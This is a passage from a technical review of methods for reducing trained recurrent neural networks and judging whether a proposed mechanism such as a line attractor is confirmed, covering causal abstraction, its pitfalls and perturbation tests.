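Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) met the same problem in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, which studied trained networks of 100 units. To preserve performance, they had to keep 88 of the 100 singular vectors in an example network that did the context task and 86 in one that produced sine waves.

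Adding a piece sometimes made the reduced network perform worse. In one network for the context task, the version with 60 pieces reached the correct endpoints in two of the task's conditions. With 61 pieces, it reached the same endpoint in both, so it made the wrong choice in one of them. The extra piece substantially changed the motion only in the small region that the state crosses at the start of a trial, but this redirected the state, and nothing later in the trial corrected the error.

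### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues concluded that a direction's importance shows up better in the network's motion than in its final error. They therefore ranked directions by their effect on the next state:

1. Choose more than 100 states, spaced evenly along the network's average trajectories in each task condition.
2. At each state, find the direction a of length 1 whose removal changes the next state most. Removal means replacing the weights W with W − a(aᵀW). Then search for further directions at right angles to those already found.
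3. Multiply each direction by the size of the change it causes, collect the results from all the states into one matrix, and take its left singular vectors in order of strength.

They call the resulting vectors operative dimensions. In their networks, step 2 has a simple solution. If r is the vector of firing rates at a state, removing the direction a changes the next state in proportion to |a·Wr|. The change is therefore largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input to the units, and zero when a is at right angles to Wr. So the ranking lists the directions in which recurrent input is strongest across the chosen states.

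Krause and colleagues defined column dimensions, which are patterns of input that the weights deliver, and row dimensions, which are patterns of activity that the weights respond to. Averaged over 20 networks per task, a small share of either kind was enough for a reduced network to do the task.

| Task | Singular vectors (one network) | Operative column dimensions | Operative row dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
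| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

These counts depend on a generous definition of preserved performance, which allows a mean squared error up to four times that of the full network, and so a typical error twice as large.

The reduced networks also reach the third rung of the ladder. As Krause and colleagues added operative dimensions, the distance between the reduced and full trajectories fell rapidly, and the first few dimensions preserved the dominant linear dynamics. Dimensions calculated from random states worked much worse than those calculated from states the network visited.

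Part of this success is unsurprising given how the ranking works. Fewer than ten dimensions held over 95 percent of the variance in the units' activity, so the recurrent input had to be concentrated in a few directions too. The reduction could still have failed, because a weak input can matter, as one did in Hawes and Nolan's network.

Ranking directions by their effect on one step can also mislead. If the integrator spends most of its time holding a value, its recurrent input lies almost entirely along (1, 0). Keeping only that dimension of the column space gives [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. This matrix has a line attractor with λ = 1, but an input of (0, 1) ends at 1 instead of 2. The reduced network can still hold a value, but it loses half of the evidence because a direction that has little effect on the next state can still have a large lasting effect.

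A further experiment connects the dimensions to the fixed-point explanation of the context task, in which each context has its own line attractor. Krause and colleagues calculated a separate set of dimensions from each context's trials. Networks built from one context's dimensions performed poorly in the other. When the researchers instead separated the trials by choice, the dimensions for one choice worked fairly well for the other. One would expect these results if both choices use the same line and the two contexts use different ones.

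Krause and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of states remains somewhat arbitrary. An average trajectory can pass through states that no single trial visits. The ranking also does not use the explanation, so its success shows that the network's connectivity is effectively simple, but not that a particular line attractor is the reason.

### Truncating only what training changed

Training starts from random weights W₀ and adds a learned change ΔW, so the trained matrix is W = W₀ + ΔW. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained networks of 256 units on a two-bit memory task, the context task, and a task comparing two pulses separated by a delay. They then kept only the R strongest components of ΔW, left W₀ intact, and measured the error.

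With no initial weights, the error fell to nearly zero at ranks 2, 4 and 6 respectively. With initial weights of various strengths, it took 2 to 10 pieces to bring the error below 5 percent of its value before training.

Fixed points are much easier to analyze in networks without initial weights. With zero input, a fixed point of such a network satisfies x* = ΔW φ(x*), where x* holds the units' activations and φ turns them into firing rates. Every fixed point is therefore a linear combination of the columns of ΔW. If ΔW has rank 2, all the fixed points lie in one plane, so a researcher can plot them all instead of relying on a search through 256 dimensions.

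A truncated network that keeps its initial weights W₀ isn't really a reduced network, because W₀ still has full rank and the network depends on it. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and left ΔW, the change from training, as it was, performance dropped sharply unless the initial weights were very weak. Training had thus produced a small change that works together with those particular random weights, so an explanation based only on ΔW would omit part of the mechanism.

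### Two units fitted to fifty

The smallest fitted network comes from Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*. On each trial of this task, a noisy stimulus appears on the left or right, and the network has to report the side. The stimulus appears on one side with 80 percent probability for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the more likely side switches without warning. The network does best if it tracks both the current stimulus and the current block.

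Schaeffer and colleagues trained a network of 50 units and found that two dimensions held 88.74 percent of the variance in its activity. They chose two directions in the network's state space, one that the output uses to report the stimulus and one from which a classifier could decode the block. They then trained a two-unit network to reproduce the large network's position along these directions throughout a session. The small network received only the starting position and the same inputs, so it had to run freely through the session rather than predict one step at a time.

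Its recurrent weights, with the stimulus belief first and the block belief second, are

A = [[0.54, 0.31], [0.19, 0.84]]

and each new state is the tanh of A times the old state plus the inputs. The input weights are about 0.2 for the stimulus belief and 0.04 for the block belief, a ratio of 5. In the full network, observations moved the state along the two directions with slopes of 0.84 and 0.18, a ratio of 4.7, so the two agree well on this point.

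The weights allow a fixed-point analysis by hand. At the origin, tanh has a slope of 1, so the recurrent Jacobian is A. Its eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.405, giving time constants of about 40 steps and 1.1 steps. The published weights have only two decimals, so the longer time constant could be anywhere from about 29 to 65 steps. With only its weight of 0.84 onto itself, the block unit would hold a value for about 6 steps. The long memory comes from the two beliefs reinforcing each other.

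If r is scaled to (1, 1.40) and ℓ·r = 1, the left eigenvector ℓ of the slow mode is about (0.24, 0.54). An observation's lasting effect is then 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.54 × 0.04 ≈ 0.07. More than two-thirds of this effect enters through the stimulus belief, the first term, so the network learns about the block mainly through its belief about the current stimulus.

The fitted network agrees well with the full network, but support for this is uneven. It got 86.87 percent of trials right, against 85.50 percent for the full network. That small advantage depends on the length of the output vector, which the fit does not constrain. The network acts once the probability of one side exceeds 0.9, so with a shorter vector it needs more evidence before acting, which would tend to raise accuracy.

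Schaeffer and colleagues compared the internal trajectories by measuring how far each network's state moves in a given number of steps, and found nearly identical values. But two states could move at the same rate in different directions, so the distance between the two states at the same step would be a better measure. Plots of the trajectories do look similar. These results come from one random seed, although the researchers report similar results for networks of 100 and 250 units.

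A two-unit network trained directly on the task failed to recognise blocks, even with four times as many training steps. In his conference slides, Schaeffer (2020) also compared a two-unit network fitted only to the large network's outputs, and attributed the preserved pattern of motion to fitting the hidden states. So if a small network built on an explanation fails to learn the task, the explanation may still be right and the training may be at fault.

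### Reduction guided by fixed points

In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) train a network that is larger than necessary and then shrink it without merging its fixed points.

Most units in these networks are linear. The rest are ReLU units, which feed zero back into the network when their values are negative. The linear rule that applies depends on which ReLU units are positive, so the state space divides into regions, and the linear model is exact within each one. If the rule is z(t+1) = F z(t) + c, a fixed point must satisfy (I − F) z = c. When I − F is invertible, this equation has exactly one solution, so the region contains at most one fixed point. A network with Q separate fixed points therefore needs at least Q regions, and since P ReLU units create at most 2ᴾ regions, P must be at least log₂ Q.

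The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a parent network with ten ReLU units, record which regions it visits, and calculate its fixed points.
2. Make one ReLU unit linear. This removes a boundary and merges the regions on either side.
3. Reject the change if it would merge two regions that contain different fixed points. Otherwise, continue with another unit, and explore every permitted sequence.
4. Build the smallest permitted networks from the parent's weights. Retrain them while the chosen units gradually become linear, with penalties for departing from the parent's states and from the signs of its remaining ReLU units.

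Tamura and Tanaka tested this method on four chaotic systems and on two-bit and three-bit memory tasks, using 30 parent networks for each. They compared it with training small networks directly.

| Task | Minimal model, direct training | Minimal model, guided reduction | Fixed points recovered after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% | 96% |
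| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras system | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| Two-bit memory | 48% | 92% | All memories, 55% of saddles |
| Three-bit memory | 29% | 78% | All memories, 41% of saddles |

The improvement is large for most tasks, although success remains rare for the five-scroll and Dadras systems. Removing units that the procedure would not have selected led to success much less often, so the fixed points contribute to the improvement. The reduced networks still made more errors than their parent networks on the memory tasks.

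Tamura and Tanaka compared the saddles with an ideal grid on which every bit is −1, 0 or 1. The parent networks matched only 37 percent of the ideal saddles for two bits and 28 percent for three, less than their reduced versions did. So the reduced networks came closer to the ideal by moving away from their parents. This is useful for finding the simplest possible memory, but it is a drawback for anyone trying to learn how the parent works.

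A trained network need not resemble the ideal grid. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network, for example, had more than one saddle between some pairs of memories.

The method also excludes line attractors. For the two-unit integrator, I − J is [[0, −1], [0, 0.5]], which has no inverse, and a single region contains infinitely many fixed points, so the bound on the number of regions doesn't apply. For a task that requires storing a continuous value, someone would first have to choose a finite set of points for the reduction to preserve.

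### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

A reduced network that does the task proves that its mechanism is possible, but not that the large network uses it. This objection applies most strongly to models written by hand, but it also applies to fitted and truncated networks. A fitted network can follow the large network's trajectories without sharing its mechanism, and a truncated network may depend on connections that hardly mattered before truncation.

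The best reply is to make the same intervention in both networks and compare the results, as Langdon and Engel did when they weakened connections in their latent circuit and in the full network. Schaeffer and colleagues did not report such a test, but their two-unit network clearly predicts that cutting either connection between the two beliefs leaves eigenvalues of 0.54 and 0.84.

| Connection cut in the two-unit network | Longest time constant | Predicted influence of earlier evidence on choices |
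|---|---|---|
| None | About 40 steps | Long-lasting |
| From stimulus belief to block belief | About 6 steps | Weaker, and fades within several steps |
| From block belief to stimulus belief | About 6 steps | Fades within two or three steps |

The two cuts shorten the memory by the same amount but affect choices differently, so a general drop in the full network's performance would not confirm the predictions.

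The rule for translating connections between perpendicular patterns doesn't apply to the cuts in the full network, because the stimulus direction p₁ and the block direction p₂ that Schaeffer and colleagues chose are 73° apart. To weaken the connection from stimulus to block by δ, the researcher subtracts δcp₁ᵀ from the weights, where c is a pattern with p₂·c = 1 and p₁·c = 0. This changes the block belief without directly changing the stimulus belief, provided the units are far from saturation. Using p₂ in place of c would also change the stimulus belief, by 29 percent as much as the block belief.

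If the full network then responds differently, the translation could be wrong rather than the mechanism. Comparing the change in the next state with the intended change helps show which is wrong. If the next state is right but the later behaviour is wrong, the reduced network is missing something.

A researcher could test the word-counting models in a similar way. Setting α to zero for all 400 modifiers corresponds to removing the modifier subspace from the GRU. The researcher should then list the reviews whose classification changes in each model, because which reviews change matters more than how much accuracy is lost. If the two lists overlap little more than chance, the extended model reaches similar accuracy by a different method from the GRU's.

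## Judging whether a mechanism is confirmed

Researchers can agree on the result of every test and still disagree about whether the mechanism is confirmed, because they hold different standards of explanation. They use at least three such standards, and a line-attractor explanation can meet one but not another.

### Prediction, difference-making and matching

By the predictive standard, a dynamical description is a good explanation if it accurately predicts what the system does, including under new conditions. The philosophers Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein defended this view for dynamical models in cognitive science. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pragmatic position, that an explanation only has to serve purposes such as prediction and control.

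The interventionist standard comes from the philosopher James Woodward. On his account, explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it, so that we can work out how it would have changed under different conditions. By this standard, a line of fixed points explains a network's output only if moving the state along the line changes the output.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed mutual manipulability as a further condition for calling something part of a mechanism. Changing the part must change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole must change the part. In a network that adds up evidence, pushing the state along the line must change the output, and giving the network evidence must move the state along the line. The second requirement is easy to meet, because an input changes many things that have no effect on the output. For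 example, evidence would also move the state of a duplicate integrator that has no effect on the output.

Causal abstraction is stricter about the form of the effect, because it compares the network with a small model built from the explanation and requires corresponding interventions on the two to have corresponding results. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal abstraction to define what it means for a system to carry out a computation. They accept the interventionist view of explanation, so their standard builds on Woodward's.

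### Two routes to the same value

The definition compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating its value from other variables. The low-level model L is the network, unrolled in time so that each unit at each time step is a separate variable. The high-level model H is the small model. The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

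Two maps connect the models. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the small model, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the small model. The match is exact if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

where Run gives the values of all the variables after the model has run.

The equation can be drawn as a square, with the network's states along the bottom and the small model's along the top. The left corners are the starting states, and the right corners are the states after the intervention and the run. One route from the bottom left to the top right goes along the bottom and then up, which means intervening on the network, letting it run, and translating the result. The other goes up and then along the top, which means translating first, making the corresponding intervention on the small model, and letting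 that run. The small model passes if both routes always end at the same value.

For the two-unit integrator, the small model is m(t+1) = m(t) + ℓ·x(t), and the translation is τ(h) = h₁ + 2h₂. Suppose the state is (2, 1), so the total is 4, and the intervention sets the total to 7. In the network, the intervention adds 3 times the right eigenvector (1, 0), which gives (5, 1). Without further input, the state moves to (6, 0.5) and then (6.5, 0.25), and h₁ + 2h₂ is 7 each time. In the small model, m changes from 4 to 7 and stays there, so the network and the small model agree. If the output is also one of the variables, the match is exact only once the fast mode has died out, because unit 1 lags behind the total.

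Geiger and colleagues allow the translation to first describe the network's state in new coordinates, for example by rotating the axes. It then assigns separate groups of these coordinates to separate variables of the small model, and can leave some unused. The researchers cite a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No grouping of its individual units matched the expected algorithm, but rotating the axes revealed a match.

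Trained networks rarely match a simple model exactly. For example, if the slowest eigenvalue is 0.99, the network is strictly speaking computing a leaky sum rather than an exact one. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network gets one input wrong and only a model with that error built in matches it exactly. They point out that the simpler model, without the error, may still explain more, partly because it lets us call the error an error.

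Researchers therefore usually report a score, which is how often the network's answer agrees with the small model's after an interchange intervention. This intervention copies the value of a variable from one run into another, for example by replacing the stored total in one trial with the total from another.

### One line attractor, four networks

The example claim is that a line attractor in units 1 and 2 stores the running total and that the output gives that total. The table shows the results of applying the three standards to this claim in four networks. All four contain the integrator in units 1 and 2 and have had time to settle.

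| Network | Does the total in units 1 and 2 predict the output? | Does changing it change the output? | Do interventions on the small model and these units match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The output is the average of this integrator and a copy | Yes | Yes, but half as much as claimed | No |
| The output comes only from the copy | Yes | No | No |
| The output adds a large, unrelated signal | No | Yes | Only if the small model includes that signal |

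The integrator in the third network meets the predictive standard even though it is idle. The claim about the second network is only half true, but it passes if we require only that the mechanism make a difference. In the fourth network, the line makes exactly the difference claimed but predicts the output badly because something else affects the output more.

The interchange score needs a baseline. Suppose the answer is the sign of the output and the totals follow a normal distribution around zero. When the total in units 1 and 2 is copied from one random trial into another, the first network matches the small model's answer 100 percent of the time, the second 75 percent and the third 50 percent. A part that has no effect on the output would therefore score 50 percent.

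### When the translation does the work

The most serious objection to causal abstraction concerns the translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly weak conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences do.
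- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has states that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

If every input puts the network in a distinct state, a flexible enough function can identify the input from the state and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After an intervention, the function can also select a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The network contributes little beyond preserving its input. A recurrent network that preserved its whole input history could therefore appear to contain a running total even if it never added anything up.

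Sutter and colleagues also show that training can find such translations. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear translation, models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly, even though they could not do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear translations. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score for linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training. One would expect this if the match were real, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, because if the same search succeeds there, the match probably comes from the translation rather than from anything the network learned.

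Some networks store variables nonlinearly, and a linear translation can miss them. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction identifies a symbol and its length gives the symbol's position. A linear translation cannot separate two occurrences of the same symbol, because both lie on one line. A researcher who tried only linear translations might wrongly conclude that the network does not store the positions. Rings and gently curved line attractors are less of a problem, because the translation only has to isolate the subspace that contains them.

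Another reply is to test on held-out cases, but these have to differ in kind from the cases used for fitting. The random models had already scored perfectly on held-out sentences, and the match failed only when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences. For a line attractor, the equivalent would be to fit the translation on short trials with small totals and test it on long trials with large ones. This requires more data, and a failure may only mean that the network itself does not generalise that far.

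### False matches with linear maps

Linear translations can also create false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem that Makelov and colleagues found. A linear map can read a value from a direction that distinguishes the inputs and write it to another direction that changes the output, even if both directions are normally active and the network never connects them.

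Sutter and colleagues showed this with a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. They found a linear translation under which a Pythia model appeared to follow the rule.

A more worrying case is the carried one in two-digit addition, because researchers had seriously proposed it as a variable. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, a linear translation could change the tens digit as if the carry had been switched on or off. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace used for this, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random subspaces left it at 99.12 ± 0.13 percent on average. With random digits, 45 percent of such sums involve a carry, so removing the variable the model really uses should have lowered accuracy far more. Sutter and colleagues caution that other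 components may have compensated, so the ablation is strong evidence, but not proof, that the subspace doesn't hold that variable.

The same mistake is possible with the four-unit network that has an idle copy. A linear map can read the total from the idle pair and shift both pairs together whenever it sets a new value. Every exchange between ordinary trials then succeeds and produces another ordinary state, so checking for unvisited states would not reveal the problem. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match shows that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but not where the network represents each variable. Here, changing only the idle pair would show whether the network uses it.

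### Thousands of explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues looked for all the explanations of a network that pass the usual tests. To make an exhaustive search possible, they chose a small feedforward network, with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two binary inputs. They considered two explanations incompatible if they answered the same question at the same level of detail but named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places in the network.

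One study found 85 parts of a network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways, all with perfect scores on interchange interventions.

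Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from parts of the network rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one explanation of this kind.

The tests in this experiment were weak, since XOR has only four combinations of inputs and two answers. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. An integrator allows many more tests, because a researcher can set the total to any value and follow its effect over time. These tests should rule out many explanations, but Méloux and colleagues did not study recurrent networks, so it is unknown how many would remain.

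Preferring the smallest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation. Networks often use more parts than they need. An explanation that kept only one mode for simplicity would misdescribe gated networks that integrate with many slow modes. Minimality is useful for deciding what to test first, but it is a poor substitute for an experiment where the remaining candidates predict different results.

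One can also leave open the choice between incompatible explanations. Two explanations that both let someone control a network's output may be equally useful for that purpose. But someone who wants to know which connections to repair, or what the network will do in a new situation, needs to know which explanation is right.

### Predicting the effects of light on the brain

Many different recurrent networks can reproduce the same recorded brain activity. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues tested whether the network that fits best also responds correctly to an intervention. Optogenetics uses light to control chosen types of cell, so experimenters can silence a brain area for a fraction of a second.

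A calculation by Sourmpis and colleagues shows why recorded activity alone may not be enough to confirm a mechanism. Suppose areas A and B always respond together, on half of all trials. In one circuit, A receives a signal on half the trials and excites B. In another, A and B receive independent signals, each on 29 percent of trials, and excite each other. At least one area receives a signal, and so both respond, on 1 − 0.71², or about 50 percent, of trials. No recording of when the areas respond can distinguish the two circuits. If the experimenter silences B, however, A responds on 50 percent of trials in the first circuit and only 29 percent in the second.

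Sourmpis and colleagues first built two simulated circuits along these lines, each with 500 spiking neurons. They fitted two main kinds of network to the activity, without using any perturbed trials:

- A generic network, with smooth units and no restrictions on its connections.
- A constrained network with spiking units, in which each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets (Dale's law), inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area, and connections between areas are sparse.

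They then did the same with recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch to a whisker. The fitted networks had 1,500 units covering six brain areas. They tested whether the networks could predict how silencing each area at different stages of a trial would change the probability of licking. In the table, a smaller distance means a closer match to the recorded activity.

| Measure | Generic network | Constrained network |
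|---|---|---|
| Simulated circuits: distance on ordinary trials | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.19 and 0.18 |
| Simulated circuits: distance on perturbed trials | 1.15 and 1.22 | 0.25 and 0.28 |
| Simulated circuits: error in predicted change of response rate | 48.5 points | 7 points |
| Mice: distance on ordinary trials | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mice: error in predicted change of licking | 21 points | 16 points |

The generic network fitted ordinary activity at least as well as the constrained network but predicted the effects of the interventions less accurately. Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the difference. Without Dale's law, the constrained network fitted ordinary trials of the simulated circuits equally well, but its distance on perturbed trials rose to 0.86 and 2.21.

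Experimenters silence an area by stimulating its inhibitory cells. A generic network can mispredict the result, probably because the unit that corresponds to an inhibitory cell may have excitatory connections, so stimulating it can have the opposite effect. Fitting the network to ordinary activity doesn't correct this error, because other connections can compensate for it.

The result for mice is weaker than the simulated one. The uncertainty ranges for the two networks' fit to ordinary trials overlap, and the difference in prediction error is only 5 points (P = 0.014). Sourmpis and colleagues also chose the strength of simulated light that made their model best reproduce the recorded licking, so the predictions were not entirely blind.

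The study did not analyse fixed points, but it is relevant to fixed-point analyses of networks fitted to brain recordings. The fixed points of such a network may describe the recorded activity well even if the network responds to perturbations differently from the brain. The network should therefore pass a perturbation test before its fixed points count as evidence about the brain's mechanism.

### Weights that the activity leaves open

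Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, show mathematically that the same problem arises in large networks with low-rank connections. In the rank-one case, a single variable z summarises the recurrent activity. Each unit has a weight m, which sets how strongly z drives it, and a weight n, which sets how strongly its firing feeds back into z. The dynamics depend on the average of n times the firing rate, so among units with the same m and inputs, only the average n affects the dynamics.

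Four such units with equal firing rates could have feedback weights of (1, 1, 1, 1), (4, 0, 0, 0) or (10, −2, −2, −2). Each set averages 1, so the three intact networks have the same dynamics and the same fixed points. But they differ in how much they depend on the first unit. Silencing it leaves three-quarters of the feedback in the first network and none in the second, and reverses the feedback's sign in the third.

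Kim and colleagues identify two more sources of ambiguity. Any invertible linear transformation of the coordinates of z can be offset by a matching change in the weights. If the activity does not vary along enough directions, for instance because the input is constant, recurrent drive, input and bias can substitute for one another.

Kim and colleagues infer a distribution of weights, choosing the one with the greatest entropy because it assumes the least beyond what the dynamics require. This is a reasonable way to avoid reading structure into arbitrary weights, but it does not show which weights the network has. The researcher must still choose the spread of n around its average. Kim and colleagues suggest that perturbations or Dale's law could narrow the choice further, as Dale's law did in the mouse study.

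### Rivals and levels

Different explanations do not always conflict. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they share a purpose and a level of detail, a condition researchers sometimes overlook. For example, the selection vector and the inhibitory circuit in the context task describe the same mechanism in two ways.

It is a mistake to treat evidence for an explanation at one level as evidence for an explanation at another. Suppose a network has ten units in a row. Each input enters unit 1, each unit passes its value to the next at every step, and the output is the sum of all ten. On trials with up to ten inputs, the output is the running total, so the one-variable model m(t+1) = m(t) + x(t) predicts it perfectly. The model also predicts the effects of interventions, because adding 3 to unit 1 raises the output by 3 for the rest of the trial, as adding 3 to m would.

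Yet this network has no line attractor. All its eigenvalues are 0, and without input its state returns to zero within ten steps. Both this chain and the two-unit integrator add up their inputs, but only the integrator stores the total on a line of fixed points. Causal abstraction can therefore confirm the algorithm without showing anything about fixed points. Analysing the eigenvalues or running a trial with eleven inputs would reveal the difference.

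A researcher can test whether two explanations are rivals by looking for an intervention for which they predict different results. The line attractor and the account by Marraffa and colleagues, which has two attractors with an unstable point between them, differ in this way. If the state starts away from those three points and the input stays constant, a line attractor for that input predicts that the state will stay where it is, while the other account predicts that it will drift towards one of the attractors. On trials too short for the drift to matter, both can be adequate descriptions.

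If no such intervention exists, and one explanation follows from the other by averaging, linearizing or leaving out detail, the two describe the same mechanism at different levels. The more detailed explanation may still predict things the other doesn't, such as the effect of cutting a connection.

### Verdicts and the wording they permit

The verdicts below are for separate questions, and one can apply to a part even if those above it do not. For example, unit 2 in the integrator is necessary for forming the memory but cannot hold it. The last column uses a line attractor as its example.

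| Verdict | Evidence needed | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Described | Slow points near the visited states, and a linear model that predicts the next state much better than assuming no change | "The activity lies near a line of slow points." |
| Predictive | Forecasts for new inputs and pushes, written down beforehand, that beat simple baselines | "The line-attractor model predicts the response to these inputs and to pushes up to this size." |
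| Necessary | Removing the part damages the behaviour, a matched control does not, and the network stays near ordinary states | "The network needs activity along this line to do the task under these conditions." |
| Sufficient | The behaviour survives when only the named part remains, with the projection specified | "This line is enough to hold the total for trials of this length." |
| Specific | Changing only the named part shifts the output by the predicted amount and spares other functions, and the results exclude the named rivals | "Position on this line stores the running total that the output uses." |
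| General across networks | The same tests succeed in networks selected beforehand, with different seeds and types of unit, and the report includes the exceptions | "Networks trained in this way usually store the total on a line attractor." |

Even the last verdict does not justify claiming that a task requires a line attractor, because Qian and Pehlevan trained networks that integrate without one.

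A mechanism can be called "confirmed" without qualification only if it meets at least the predictive and specific verdicts, for a named behaviour and a stated range of conditions. The specific verdict matters most because no other verdict in the table requires the part to have the effect proposed in the explanation.
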